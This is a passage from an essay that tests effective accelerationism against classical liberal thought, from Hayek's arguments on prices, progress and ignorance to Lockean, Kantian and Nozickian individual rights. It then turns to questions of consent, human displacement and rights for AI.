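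He adds that economic problems arise only when something changes, and that the main one is adapting quickly. An accelerationist can fairly quote him on this, but adapting quickly to events is different from making events happen faster. When tin becomes scarce, its users cut back, the higher price attracts new supply, and the shortage eases. This is negative feedback, a term Hayek himself used for it in a 1968 lecture on competition. Land treats negative feedback as a restraint on the market, but in Hayek's account much of the restraint comes from the market itself. If electricity becomes scarce, its price rises, and an AI company has a reason to build fewer data centres even if no government has asked it to.

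### The rules a market needs

Prices can do this only where people know who owns what and can rely on one another's promises. The cannery can't sell its spare tin if anyone may walk in and take it.

Hayek's fullest account of these conditions is *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979. It distinguishes two kinds of order. A *cosmos* is an order nobody designed, such as a market or a language, while a *taxis* is an organisation somebody set up for a purpose, such as an army or a firm. A cosmos forms because its members follow certain rules, even if they cannot explain them.

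Hayek calls the legal rules "rules of just conduct". They apply to everybody, mostly forbid things, and do not aim at any particular result. He took their core from David Hume: people keep what they own, transfer it only by consent, and do what they have promised. Barry (1982), in a study of spontaneous order, quotes Hayek's claim that such rules protect a private domain for each person and so allow a much more complex order than anyone could deliberately arrange.

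Barry then asks where the rules come from. Nobody could ever reform them if they also had to grow without a designer, but if somebody has to write them, the undesigned market depends on some deliberate design. Hayek preferred law that judges develop case by case. But he accepted, as Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* explains, that such law can develop badly, for instance in favour of a ruling elite, and that legislators may then have to correct it. An accelerationist therefore cannot call a new law on AI un-Hayekian merely because a parliament wrote it.

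### Where Hayek sounds like an accelerationist

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek contrasts a society that allows everything except what its general rules forbid with one that forbids everything except what its officials allow. He thinks people are free only in the first. On this view, an inventor who needs a permit for every experiment is not free, however helpful the officials are. Accelerationists' complaints about permits are therefore Hayekian.

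In the third chapter of the book, Hayek goes further and argues that nobody can set the goal of progress in advance, because progress consists in finding out what people did not know, and their discoveries change what they want. He doubts that anyone can say whether people are happier than they would have been if progress had stopped a thousand years ago, and he says the answer does not matter. "Progress is movement for movement's sake", he writes, which sounds much like Land's claim that capitalism grows in order to grow.

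Hayek also defends inequality because he thinks it speeds up progress. He argues that cars and refrigerators reached ordinary households only because richer people had paid for the early, expensive versions, and he compares the rich to scouts who find the route for everyone else. He admits that progress destroys things people love, such as the settled life of Europe's mountain peasants, and that a majority would probably end progress if it could vote on every change. He warns that even a small drop in the rate of advance "might be fatal to us".

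These passages are less accelerationist in context. Hayek goes on to say that people enjoy the gift of their intelligence when they learn something new, so he values progress for what it does for human minds. His warning about a fatal slowdown concerns the world of 1960. People in poor countries had recently realised that they could abolish hunger and disease, and he feared that disappointing them would lead to war. He thought that once they had caught up, rich countries might again be able to choose whether to keep progressing at the same rate.

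Still, the chapter helps accelerationists in one respect. Hayek argues that it doesn't matter whether progress makes people better off, because they get more satisfaction from striving than from having. If he is right, a critic can hardly object to a change on the ground that it makes people worse off. But Hayek offers little evidence for this psychological claim, and it may not hold for a peasant who has just lost his farm.

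In the book's postscript, *Why I am Not a Conservative*, Hayek says that conservatives fear change and want some authority to keep it orderly, while liberals accept it "even if we cannot predict where it will lead". He thinks the urgent task in most of the world is to sweep away obstacles to growth. He particularly objects to conservatives who use government power to limit the rate of change to what suits the timid.

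Yet the postscript also contains his clearest objection to treating politics as a question of speed. Hayek says that a tug of war between progressives and conservatives can change only how fast a society moves, and that a liberal should first ask where it ought to go. He places socialists, conservatives and liberals at the corners of a triangle, rather than on the usual line with socialists at one end, conservatives at the other and liberals in the middle. People who sort every view of AI into acceleration or deceleration are also placing political views on a single line.

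When Hayek asks where society should go, he means whether its institutions should become more or less coercive. This is consistent with his view that nobody can predict where change will lead, because a person can work for less coercion without knowing what people will invent once they are freer. Hayek thinks liberals should welcome unplanned change in how people live and trade, but he sees a strong case for caution about rapid change in institutions and public policy.

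Hayek comes closest to Verdon in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), although scholars disagree about how much of it his editor, W. W. Bartley, wrote. The book explains why people follow rules, such as respect for property and honest dealing, that nobody invented for their benefits. Groups that happened to adopt these rules could trade more widely and feed more people, so they grew and absorbed or displaced their neighbours. Hayek treats the number of people a custom can sustain as one sign of its value. Verdon also believes that cultures compete and that growth shows which ones work.

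However, Hayek judged an economic order by how many human lives it supports. An economy of machines that traded with one another and supported nobody, which is roughly where Land thinks capitalism is heading, would score zero by that measure. Hayek also denied that a custom's survival proves it good, remarking that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. *Hayek's Fatal Conceit*, published by the anarchist think tank C4SS, disputes his history, objecting that capitalism "required centrally directed social engineering for its establishment". If governments imposed much of the modern economic order by force, its spread is poor evidence that unplanned rules prevailed in fair competition.

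### What ignorance is an argument for

Hayek's case for freedom rests chiefly on everyone's ignorance, according to a passage reprinted in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*. Nobody knows enough to decide for everybody else, so he wants to leave people free to use what they know for their own purposes. Those purposes need not include growth. Suppose most workers in a country choose a four-day week and the economy grows more slowly as a result. Hayek would have no grounds to object, because they know better than he does what the extra day off is worth to them. If the government then taxed them to pay for faster growth, it would be replacing their judgement with its own.

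"Accelerate" can mean two things that Hayek would have judged differently. One is removing obstacles and accepting whatever speed results, which he supported. The other is making growth as fast as possible, which gives a whole society a single goal, something he thought only a planner would try to do. E/acc writers tend to argue for the first when they criticise regulation and for the second when they measure a civilisation by the energy it uses.

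Accelerationists could reply that the difference hardly matters, since competition forces everyone to hurry. Hayek partly agreed, and wrote that no individual can choose whether to take part in progress. But he counted this lack of choice among the drawbacks of progress, and it does not show that people should accept as much of those drawbacks as possible.

Hayek's argument from ignorance also applies to anyone who claims to know where history is going. In the chapter on progress, he says that people can learn something about the forces behind it, but never enough to make specific predictions. He calls it absurd to turn such knowledge into laws of evolution that people must follow, and he criticises those who treated every foolish thing in history as necessary "and therefore right". Verdon's advice to follow the will of the universe and Land's certainty that humans are only temporary hosts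 are both very close to the views Hayek was criticising.

Accelerationists can use the same argument against their opponents, since anyone who predicts in detail how AI will destroy humanity also claims to know a great deal. The argument is a fair reason to distrust detailed forecasts of disaster, but it doesn't justify expecting AI to be safe, because if we can't predict what a technology will do, we can't predict that it will be harmless.

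### The religion of the engineers

In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), Hayek wrote a history of people who combined faith in technology with a theory of where history was going. He traced them to the École Polytechnique, which the French revolutionary government founded in 1794 to train engineers. He thought the school produced a new type of person, who saw sense only in what people had deliberately constructed and who approached society as an engineering problem. He did not blame the great scientists who taught there, most of whom stayed out of politics.

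In 1798 the aristocrat Henri de Saint-Simon moved in opposite the École Polytechnique and tried to learn science by inviting its professors to dinner. In 1803 he proposed a "Council of Newton". Subscribers would gather at Newton's tomb and elect 21 mathematicians, scientists, writers, painters and musicians to represent God on earth in place of the Pope and his clergy. Local councils would organise worship and research in temples of Newton. After Saint-Simon's death in 1825, his followers came to want banks to direct all economic activity. Hayek called his chapter on their leader, Prosper Enfantin, and his circle "The Religion of the Engineers". Enfantin, who had studied at the Polytechnique, ridiculed the idea that a society could exist without an intelligence to direct it.

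The political scientist Henry Farrell has applied this phrase to Silicon Valley in several essays. On the blog Crooked Timber, he compares Andreessen's belief in "overcoming nature" with an early Saint-Simonian journal's declaration that humanity's destiny was to "exploit and modify external nature". He argues that both creeds dismiss present disagreements by appealing to a magnificent future, and treat people who oppose a small, self-chosen elite as enemies of progress.

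In *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*, published in The Economist in December 2023, Farrell extends the comparison to people who fear AI. He describes two sects, one that worships progress and one that lives in terror of godlike machines, and recalls Hayek's gleeful account of the Saint-Simonians splitting into feuding groups. Farrell also quotes the musician Grimes, who wanted the heads of AI companies and others who understand the technology to set policy for it in a "Council of Elrond", a name taken from *The Lord of the Rings*. Her proposal resembles the Council of Newton, but it would give a few experts authority over everyone, which is what e/acc writers say they most want to avoid.

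That is also the obvious reply to Farrell, since accelerationists trust markets rather than a council as the Saint-Simonians did. An investor who backs the wrong machine loses money and eventually has to stop, whereas a council with a nation's banks behind it could go on making the same mistake for years. Farrell accepts the difference in *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, where he calls the newer creed the religion of the engineers "with the valences reversed", because its followers worship markets and AI instead of the state. The blogger Kevin Drum, who admits he had not read Andreessen's manifesto, replies differently in *Progress is good*, pointing out that faith in progress is two or three centuries old and that the world's prosperity depends on technology. Hayek believed that too, so he can't have objected to the Saint-Simonians merely for having faith in progress.

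The reply about markets answers only half of Hayek's criticism. He attacked the Saint-Simonians for wanting to direct society, but also for claiming to have found a "law of development" that let them predict its future. They thought history alternated between periods when people shared a theory and periods when they struggled against one another, and that it would end in a universal association of mankind. Auguste Comte, who had worked for Saint-Simon, concluded that people need only discover which social system civilisation was tending to produce and then help bring it about. Verdon's argument has the same form, except that he expects civilisation to produce competing organisations and ever more intelligence. The objection applies less to Andreessen, because he endorses David Deutsch's view that the future is open.

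### Reef, garden and factory

A dispute about Hayek's metaphors bears on how much government his market needs. In *Garden, Swarm, Factory*, a 2025 essay in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian thinks Hayek saw the economy much as one might see a coral reef, a huge structure that tiny creatures build without a plan. But in his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek also asked statesmen to cultivate society as a gardener cultivates plants, controlling only some of the conditions in which they grow.

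According to Slobodian, Silicon Valley later abandoned Hayek's image of the gardener. In the 1990s its writers preferred the image of a self-governing swarm, like a flock of starlings, and libertarians on the "tech-accelerationist fringe" came to see Hayek as a sellout to the welfare state. Slobodian believes Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have since replaced the swarm with the factory, where managers monitor and optimise everything and aim for monopoly.

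The technology critic Evgeny Morozov disputes most of this in *The Race That Never Ends*, also in The Ideas Letter. He argues that the reef and the garden belong together, since Hayek wanted gardeners rather than planners in charge because society organises itself as a reef does. He quotes the Hayek scholar Stefan Kolev, who compares Hayek's state to an English garden, where the gardener sets the general pattern of the beds and lets the plants grow, unlike a French garden, where he controls every plant. Morozov also accuses Slobodian of confusing *cosmos* with *taxis*. A Tesla factory is a *taxis*, an organisation, and Hayek never expected organisations to run like markets, so a firm may pursue efficiency, or even monopoly, without contradicting anything Hayek wrote.

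Morozov has the better reading of Hayek, and he is right that a manager's remarks about a factory do not amount to a theory of society. But his defence does not cover Slobodian's example of Alexander Karp, an associate of Thiel's, who argues in a recent book that the technology industry should use its abilities to remake the state. Anyone who wants to run a government by a company's methods is applying the methods of a *taxis* where Hayek wanted general rules.

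The two critics agree that Hayek kept a role for the state as a gardener that maintains the rules markets need, and this matters more for accelerationism than their differences. Someone who wants to remove every restraint on technology has adopted Hayek's idea of spontaneous order but left out the rules. Morozov observes that many of Hayek's followers have also lost interest in the gardening state now that the Cold War is over.

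### Can Hayek's argument defend a few giant AI companies?

A handful of very large companies build the most capable AI systems. Each is a *taxis*, in which a few executives decide which models to train and what those models will refuse to do for millions of users. Hayek's 1945 essay makes it harder to defend such an industry in the name of decentralisation. It describes competition as planning by many separate people, and monopoly as a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, which few people like when they see it.

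A few rivals are not a monopoly, though, and users combine what they buy with their own knowledge. Hayek's shipper could ask an AI system to match cargoes with half-empty ships, but he would still be the one who knew which captain to trust. Four or five competing firms might help millions of people make their own decisions, as long as customers can switch and new firms can enter.

Hayek also worried less about the size of firms as he grew older. He came to think that the harm came from preventing competition rather than from monopoly itself, and he did not trust officials with the discretion to decide which firms were too big. But he made an exception for a supplier people cannot do without. If one person owns the only spring in an oasis, he can make the settlers do almost anything, and Hayek counted this as coercion. For such cases, he suggested requiring the monopolist to treat all customers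 alike. If most businesses came to depend on one AI company as the settlers depend on the spring, a Hayekian could apply the same general rule to it, which would leave little to officials' discretion.

Hayek's praise of the rich as scouts also comes with conditions. Farrell thinks Hayek's remarks about elites help technology founders justify their ambitions, and they probably do. But Hayek insisted that elites must keep their position "under the same rules that apply to all others", without privilege or monopoly from the state. In the chapter on progress he wrote that a society where the first to rise use political power to keep others down would be no better than an egalitarian one, which was severe criticism coming from him. He also assumed that knowledge spreads freely once somebody has paid to discover it, and conceded that a great gap between the leaders and everyone else might be a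 reason for concern. An AI company meets these conditions if it stays slightly ahead by making better products, but not if it asks for a licence only it could obtain. Hayek's argument therefore supports accelerationists who oppose such licences.

The hardest question for accelerationists who rely on Hayek is whether his argument would still hold if AI became as powerful as they expect. Slobodian describes an engineer who agrees with Hayek that no person can know the whole economy and concludes that people must therefore trust the machine. Hayek would have replied that the machine has the same problem as a government planning ministry. A shipper may not know what he would pay for space on a ship until someone offers it to him, so neither the machine nor the ministry could collect that information beforehand. This is a good reply about existing machines, but it may not hold for the AI that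 accelerationists expect.

But Hayek said that if people were omniscient, there would be little case for liberty. The more a machine knew about what people want and how to provide it, the weaker his argument for leaving decisions to them would be, and the stronger the position of whoever controlled it. In 1960 he feared that governments would soon have the technical means to overpower the spontaneous forces on which progress depends. Someone who expects superhuman machines and still wants people to be free needs a reason for liberty that does not depend on human ignorance, such as Locke's belief that people have rights.

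## Does the individual keep rights that progress may not override?

Several liberals defended liberty because they thought each person has a standing that nobody may sacrifice to make society richer or cleverer. This argument does not depend on human ignorance. Land rejects the idea of such a standing, Verdon does not support it in his writings, and Andreessen seems to take it for granted.

### Why liberals put persons first

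Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise* that every man has "a property in his own person", which later writers call self-ownership. A man who owns himself also owns his work, and so he comes to own the acorns he gathers or the field he clears. Anyone who forces him to work takes something that was already his. But Locke thought this ownership was limited because people ultimately belong to God, so a man may not kill himself or sell himself into slavery. A ruler therefore can't claim that his subjects gave him ownership of their lives, because they never had the power to do so.

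Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A customer uses the baker as a means to get bread, but the baker has agreed to the sale for his own purposes. A man who borrows money with no intention of repaying it uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to a plan he knows nothing about. Kant adds that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. He says skill and hard work have a market price. So a translator keeps her dignity even if her work loses value because a machine does it better and more cheaply.

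John Rawls was a social liberal, but many classical liberals accept his objection to adding up gains and losses across people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that utilitarians, who judge actions by total welfare, ignore the separateness of persons. When someone goes to the dentist, the same person has the pain now and the healthy teeth later. But suppose a power project would save each of 10,000 households $100 and cost one farmer $300,000. The net gain is $700,000, but the farmer gets none of the households' savings.

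The households could pay the farmer $300,000 and still be better off. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. So liberals let some rights give way to progress if the holder is compensated, but nobody can compensate a person whom a project kills.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. A sheriff whose goal was to minimize rights violations would frame an innocent man if that would stop a mob from killing five people. A side constraint forbids this. Nozick's reason was that there are only different people with their own lives, and no larger social being who suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. He left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

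Mill, though a classical liberal, said he would not rely on any idea of abstract right. He defended liberty because it serves people's permanent interests. An accelerationist who cares about total welfare therefore has some precedent in classical liberalism. But Mill counted only the welfare of beings who can feel, and he thought everyone needs secure rights to live well.

### Hosts, meta-organisms and masters

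Land begins his 2017 essay by warning readers that they will probably be too slow to deal with accelerationism coherently. He says "you" stands for a bearer of "the opinions of mankind", a phrase from the American Declaration of Independence. The Declaration's signers thought they owed mankind an explanation, but Land thinks people will form their opinions too late to matter. He does not promise that acceleration will benefit people, so showing that it harms them does not refute him. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by a philosopher who has written a book on Land, contrasts Land's darker view with that of terrorists and "tech bros", who both see accelerationism as a weapon they can use.

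Verdon's position is harder to classify. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes firms and states as "meta-organisms" that belong to a larger organism, civilisation, and get resources by being useful to it. For a liberal, a firm is a tool, and its owners do not wrong it by closing it when it stops being useful. But if a person is just a smaller organism in the same hierarchy, her claim to resources also depends on her usefulness. Verdon does not draw this conclusion, but nothing in the *Notes* rules it out.

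He came close to it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said he was "for death", because companies, empires and people must all eventually make room for something new. He gave the example of a king who never died, whose society would stop adapting. He also favours longer lives, and he applies the argument to himself, since he expects better versions of himself to come along. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because a constitution that limits terms of office can remove a ruler without anyone having to die.

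Verdon also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning he does not mind whether intelligent beings are made of cells. He calls himself a post-humanist and believes consciousness must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He rejects the view that people should improve only human beings, and compares it to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks human intelligence is the best possible kind, but the discovery that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe gave no one a reason to treat its inhabitants worse. Kant believed that other planets had rational inhabitants, and he based dignity on reason rather than on humanity's place in the universe.

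Verdon also argues that humans would not exist if earlier species had feared evolutionary forks. But people can be glad that evolution produced them without thinking that their ancestors had a duty to die out. A fork can also leave both branches alive, as the one between humans and chimpanzees did.

Verdon cares whether his successors have experiences. He dismisses the fear of "zombies", intelligent machines without consciousness, because he thinks conscious minds would outcompete them. He offers no evidence for this. If he is wrong, the universe might fill with machines that capture a great deal of energy but experience nothing. His concern for consciousness separates him from Land, but he cares about how much of it exists rather than about the particular people who have it now. Rawls objected to the same thing in the utilitarians.

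Andreessen disagrees with Verdon here, although *Superhuman Fantasies* (Low, 2026) describes Andreessen as a self-proclaimed de facto spokesman for e/acc. The manifesto on a16z's website compares societies to sharks, which "grow or die", but it values growth partly because it brings "higher well being". Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen's boast that "we are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", but it is unclear who "we" are. C. S. Lewis warned in 1943 that what people call man's power over nature is often some people's power over others, with nature as the instrument. In the same way, a few people could use a technology that humanity has mastered to rule everyone else.

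Andreessen calls markets an individualistic way to reach better collective outcomes. This treats individualism as a method justified by its collective outcomes. If another method produced better outcomes, he would need a further reason to leave individuals alone.

### What growth is for

The conservative political analyst Yuval Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, welcomes Andreessen's attack on despair but thinks it leaves out future generations. He finds the problem in Ecclesiastes, where a rich builder comes to hate his work because he must leave it to a successor who may be a fool. Levin thinks modern societies suffer from a similar vanity, frightening themselves with visions of disaster that excuse them from the duller work of building for the people who will come after them.

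Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because populations are falling and resources are limited. Levin replies that technology can't sustain growth for generations without more workers and customers, and that a society builds for the future when it welcomes children. He wants Andreessen to have a "fuller anthropology", meaning an account of what human beings are and what makes their lives go well. For Levin, this means putting families and communities first, and occasionally slowing technology for their sake.

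The economic part of Levin's argument might fail if machines could do most of the work and research, because output could then grow while the population shrank. But that would make the question in his title harder for Andreessen to answer, since each year there would be fewer people to enjoy the growth. Liberals would also point out that some people do not want families. Levin does not propose to force anyone, but even a full account of the good life does not establish what a government may impose on people who reject it.

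Verdon also appeals to future people, arguing on the podcast that a larger civilisation could support more human lives and that people today have a responsibility to those who might live them. Unlike Levin, who has in mind the children present generations will raise, Verdon is thinking of how many people a larger civilisation could hold. Some utilitarians would count all of those possible lives in full. On a rights-based view, never coming to exist is not a loss to anyone, unlike being sacrificed to make room for more people.

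Levin's harshest words are for Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented deaths. He calls this "embarrassing moral imbecility" but does not explain what is wrong with it. Nozick's theory offers an explanation, because a murderer violates a right not to be killed, while on Nozick's view nobody has a right that others invent a cure. Andreessen could make a better version of the argument. If a dying patient wants to buy a drug and a company wants to sell it, an official who forbids the sale interferes with both, and the patient may die as a result. That is a serious liberal objection to some regulation, but not to every rule that slows research.

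Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, wants growth as much as Andreessen does. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he argues that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they promote human well-being. He would therefore have a reason to reject a technology that made people's lives worse, whereas someone who measures progress by energy use would not.

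Crawford applied the same standard to e/acc in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay on his blog The Roots of Progress. He loved the movement's ambition but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He thought it needed a philosophy because it had no good answers about risk, safety and governance. He wrote that one of the best things about a wealthy future is not dying, so safety is part of progress and engineers have to achieve it like anything else. Verdon had already published an argument for e/acc, but Crawford was right that it did not settle those questions.

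In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, Crawford adopts the psychologist Steven Pinker's definition of humanism as "the goal of maximizing human flourishing". This definition makes humans the beneficiaries of progress, but it does not protect any particular person, because a planner might raise total flourishing by ruining a few people to benefit many. Pinker includes freedom among the things to maximise, but Nozick's sheriff, who framed an innocent man, could also claim to be protecting as much freedom as possible. Crawford adds that humans deserve to flourish. If he means each human, he has the beginnings of an individual right, but he then needs to limit what may be done to maximise flourishing.

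The chapter's title comes from a chorus in Sophocles' play *Antigone* that praises people for learning to sail, plough and cure diseases. The chorus also warns that such cleverness leads to evil as well as good, and it honours those who keep the laws. In the play, a king condemns a young woman to death for burying her brother against his orders. Sophocles evidently thought that admiring human achievement did not settle what a ruler may do to one person.

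### Whose consent?

Mike Brock, a former technology executive, makes consent central to his criticism in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*. He argues that accelerationists present one technological future as inevitable, which leaves people nothing to decide, and treat anyone who objects as an obstacle. He also argues that they rank human values below a cosmic purpose, which makes technology an end in itself rather than a means to human ends. Brock's alternative is philosophical liberalism, in which technology remains subject to democratic accountability, ethical oversight and "meaningful consent".

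Brock's charge about ends fits Verdon's *Notes* much better than Andreessen's manifesto, but he doesn't distinguish between the two. His charge of inevitability fits some of Verdon's statements but not all. On the podcast, Verdon tells listeners that they are "far more in control of the future than you think" and urges them to start companies. But Brock is right that Verdon offers a narrow choice. Verdon says people can either join the acceleration or get left behind and "move back in the forest".

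The Amish show why the right to refuse matters. Most avoid cars and the electricity grid, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Wisconsin could not force their children to attend high school. North America now has roughly 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double about every 20 years. Verdon probably would not interfere with them, since he says that e/acc does not tell people how to live and that he wants many subcultures to compete. But he gives no rule for what should happen if a company needs Amish farmland for a power station, whereas a liberal would start from the farmers' ownership of the land.

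Brock does not make clear whose consent technology requires. If he means the majority's, a classical liberal would object that two people do not need their neighbours' permission to trade, and that a majority can't consent to harm on behalf of the person who suffers it. If he means each individual's, almost no invention would be possible, because every new product affects someone who did not agree to it. Locke required a person's own consent for some things, such as taking control of her body, and let representatives decide others, such as taxes. Brock needs a similar division, and his argument is strongest where accelerationists propose to change what happens to people's bodies, property or legal standing.

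### Does a cleverer mind have greater rights?

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) raises a problem for all the humanists. Humanism as we know it might end if artificial minds could outdo people at everything, and the author wonders what moral frame would replace it. The essay says extinction-minded accelerationists seem insane, but it takes seriously the possibility that humans could be replaced.

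Thomas Jefferson gave one liberal answer in an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people. He wrote that whatever talents they had were no measure of their rights. Isaac Newton understood more than other people, but "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson kept hundreds of people in slavery, but his failure to live by this principle does not make it false. By the same principle, a machine cleverer than Newton would have no right to rule over people or their property.

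Nozick was less sure. He noticed that many people are willing to sacrifice animals for human benefit but not one human being for another. He imagined a scale on which some beings may be sacrificed only for the sake of higher ones, and suggested that "perhaps we occupy status 2", with something above us. An accelerationist could take up that suggestion. The obvious reply is that rights depend on reaching a threshold, such as being able to reason about one's own life, and that exceeding it earns no extra rights. But someone who denies animals rights because people are more intelligent would find it harder to reject the same argument when it favors a more intelligent machine over people.

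In their 2022 book *Prometheus and Gaia*, the philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim attack the idea of a higher being to whom people owe such a sacrifice. They compare accelerationists, who worship machines, with environmental pessimists, who worship nature. In the chapter *Coincidence of Opposites*, they argue that both groups, despite their apparent opposition, treat the human being as a "drag" on something superior. They quote a character in the 2017 film *Jungle* who calls people a cancer on the natural world and wants to put a computer in charge.

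Fluss and Frim trace the agreement to a shared theory of knowledge. They say both groups deny that universal standards exist apart from particular experiences or methods. On this view, either people make up standards as they go along or standards emerge from matter itself. This is a problem for anyone who calls artificial intelligence superior, because if standards come from the process itself, "superior" just means whatever the process produces next, and nobody has a reason to make sacrifices for it. The argument works well against Land but less well against Verdon, who claims that energy provides an objective measure. However, energy is not a measure of worth, even if it can be measured objectively.

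The argument also counts against some liberals. Hayek thought that moral rules emerged through long trial and error, so he could not easily join Fluss and Frim in appealing to universal reason. Universal standards have also been applied unequally. *Accelerationism*, an earlier chapter by Fluss and Frim, discusses "Blaccelerationists", who stress that white humanists excluded Black people from their idea of the human. Abolitionists such as Frederick Douglass responded to similar exclusions by demanding that Americans apply their principles to everyone. Without a universal standard, it is hard to explain why such exclusions were wrong.

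Fluss and Frim want a humanism that is rationalist "without being anthropocentric", centred on reason rather than the human species. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, is more concerned with how people come to see themselves. She never mentions accelerationism, but objects to the word "superhuman". Researchers once hoped to build a machine equal to the human mind, she says, but OpenAI's charter now defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This leaves out everything people do that has no market price, such as playing with a child. When she tells audiences that a chatbot only predicts language patterns, someone often replies that humans are no different.

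Vallor also thinks this affects politics. Graeff (2025), reviewing her book *The AI Mirror*, quotes her warning that "when we can no longer know ourselves, we can no longer govern ourselves". People who see themselves as slow machines may not object when faster ones take over their decisions, and they could stop using their legal rights even while they still have all of them.

Vallor's essay dates from May 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. She also states as a fact that they have no experiences, which some philosophers and scientists dispute. But her main point does not depend on how capable AI is or whether it has experiences. Kant thought a person's dignity had nothing to do with how well she worked, so a machine that worked better would not take it away. Research would have to establish whether talk of superhuman AI changes how people see themselves. Vallor's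 own examples suggest that machines can lead people to value human activities more, since she notes that people came to value cooking more highly after the microwave oven arrived.

### Verdon's defence and the record of growth

Verdon denies that he wants anyone harmed. The New Atlantis reports that he and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. On the podcast, Verdon says that effective altruists and e/acc both want humanity to flourish but measure progress differently. He thinks effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, and that someone could score well on that measure by scrolling through TikTok forever. Nozick raised a similar worry when he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to live real lives. Verdon measures energy instead, but a government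 could use a lot of energy heating the sea without making anyone better off.

He also expects people and AI to do well together, because companies run the AI systems that customers find useful, so the market selects for helpful ones, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He thinks people will increasingly combine with their machines and live alongside entirely artificial minds.

This account is reasonable now, while people do the buying. It would be less reassuring if machines came to do most of the buying, because the market would then select for what suits machines. A person working with a machine also may not always do better than a machine alone. For some years after computers beat the world chess champion, a human player with a computer could beat the best computers playing alone, but the programs then improved so much that the human partner had little to add. Verdon hopes that the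 process will favour people, but a right would protect them even if it did not.

A stronger reply is that growth has done more for ordinary people than any doctrine of dignity. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. Those children needed clean water and vaccines more than they needed Kant's philosophy. Because liberals value persons, this gives them a strong reason to want growth to continue.

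Growth and rights do not usually conflict. Building a sewer or inventing a vaccine does not require a government to sacrifice anybody. When growth and rights do conflict, growth alone is a poor guide. Soviet industry grew extremely fast in the 1930s. The government seized grain from the countryside to help pay for it, and the millions of people who starved gained nothing from higher output in later years.

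The claim may also get the history wrong. Deirdre McCloskey, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", argued in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that the modern rise in living standards began when people in north-western Europe started respecting ordinary traders and inventors and leaving them free to try things. If she is right, dignity was one of the causes of growth. Her view is far from settled, and other historians give more weight to coal, science or political institutions.

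### Extending rights and replacing people

Some accelerationists draw on liberal thought to argue that if people have rights because they can reason or feel, an artificial mind that can do the same should have rights too. Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* supports their case by defining a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can recognise itself at different times. Locke also retold a traveller's story about a parrot that answered a prince's questions. He said that such a creature would be a rational parrot, not a man, but on his definition it might still be a person.

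The argument is sound, and a liberal who accepts its premise has no good reason to make an exception for silicon machines. Verdon takes a step in that direction by supporting free speech for language models. It remains uncertain whether any AI system reasons or feels in the required sense. Vallor is certain that none did in 2024. When she put her objections to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he asked what would stop a silicon machine from performing any computation that a brain can.

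Liberals would also have to work out which rights fit the new beings. If a mind could copy itself a million times overnight, giving each copy a vote would end democracy for everyone else.

Rights for AI would be awkward for accelerationists too. If an AI system were a person, it would own itself, and no company could sell it, alter it without permission or delete it when customers lost interest. Verdon's comparison with dogs assumes that companies may keep the useful systems and discard the rest, which is acceptable only if the systems are tools rather than persons. He therefore can't reassure people by pointing to market selection and also argue that the same systems deserve rights.

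Giving rights to new beings is also different from letting them replace existing ones. Men did not lose the vote when women gained it. A newcomer to a country may deserve the same protection as existing residents, but that does not entitle him to their houses. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critique in Truthdig, describes people in Silicon Valley who aren't troubled by human extinction as long as a "posthuman" species replaces us. Even if that species deserved every right people have, it would not follow that people should give up theirs.

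If a woman chooses to replace parts of her brain with electronics, she is exercising her self-ownership, and Mill would have defended her. If a government or company did it without her consent for the good of civilisation, it would be an assault, even if she became cleverer. Verdon may be willing to make room for better versions of himself, but neither he nor anyone else can consent for her.

Individual rights do not protect everything humanists care about. If every person freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone's rights being violated, because the species is not a person. Levin would consider that a terrible loss, but he would need his account of human flourishing to explain why, since a theory of rights could not.

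Purchases that all seem voluntary might also displace people gradually. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people have property and votes. But if machines, or the few people who owned them, could outbid everyone else for land and energy, those without savings might be unable to afford food. Locke allowed people to claim land and goods from nature only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick kept a version of this condition, under which nobody may buy up all the drinking water and charge whatever he likes for it. The welfare system that Andreessen accepts could help meet that condition, but Verdon's *Notes* contain nothing comparable.

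## Which harms may a liberal state prevent, and do accelerationists accept those limits?

Rights forbid a government or a company to sacrifice people on purpose, but new technology more often hurts people by accident. Liberals agree that the state may protect people from one another, but disagree about how likely or serious a harm must be before the state may act in advance. Andreessen has little objection to punishing people after they do harm, but he objects to most prevention because he thinks delaying new technology also kills people.

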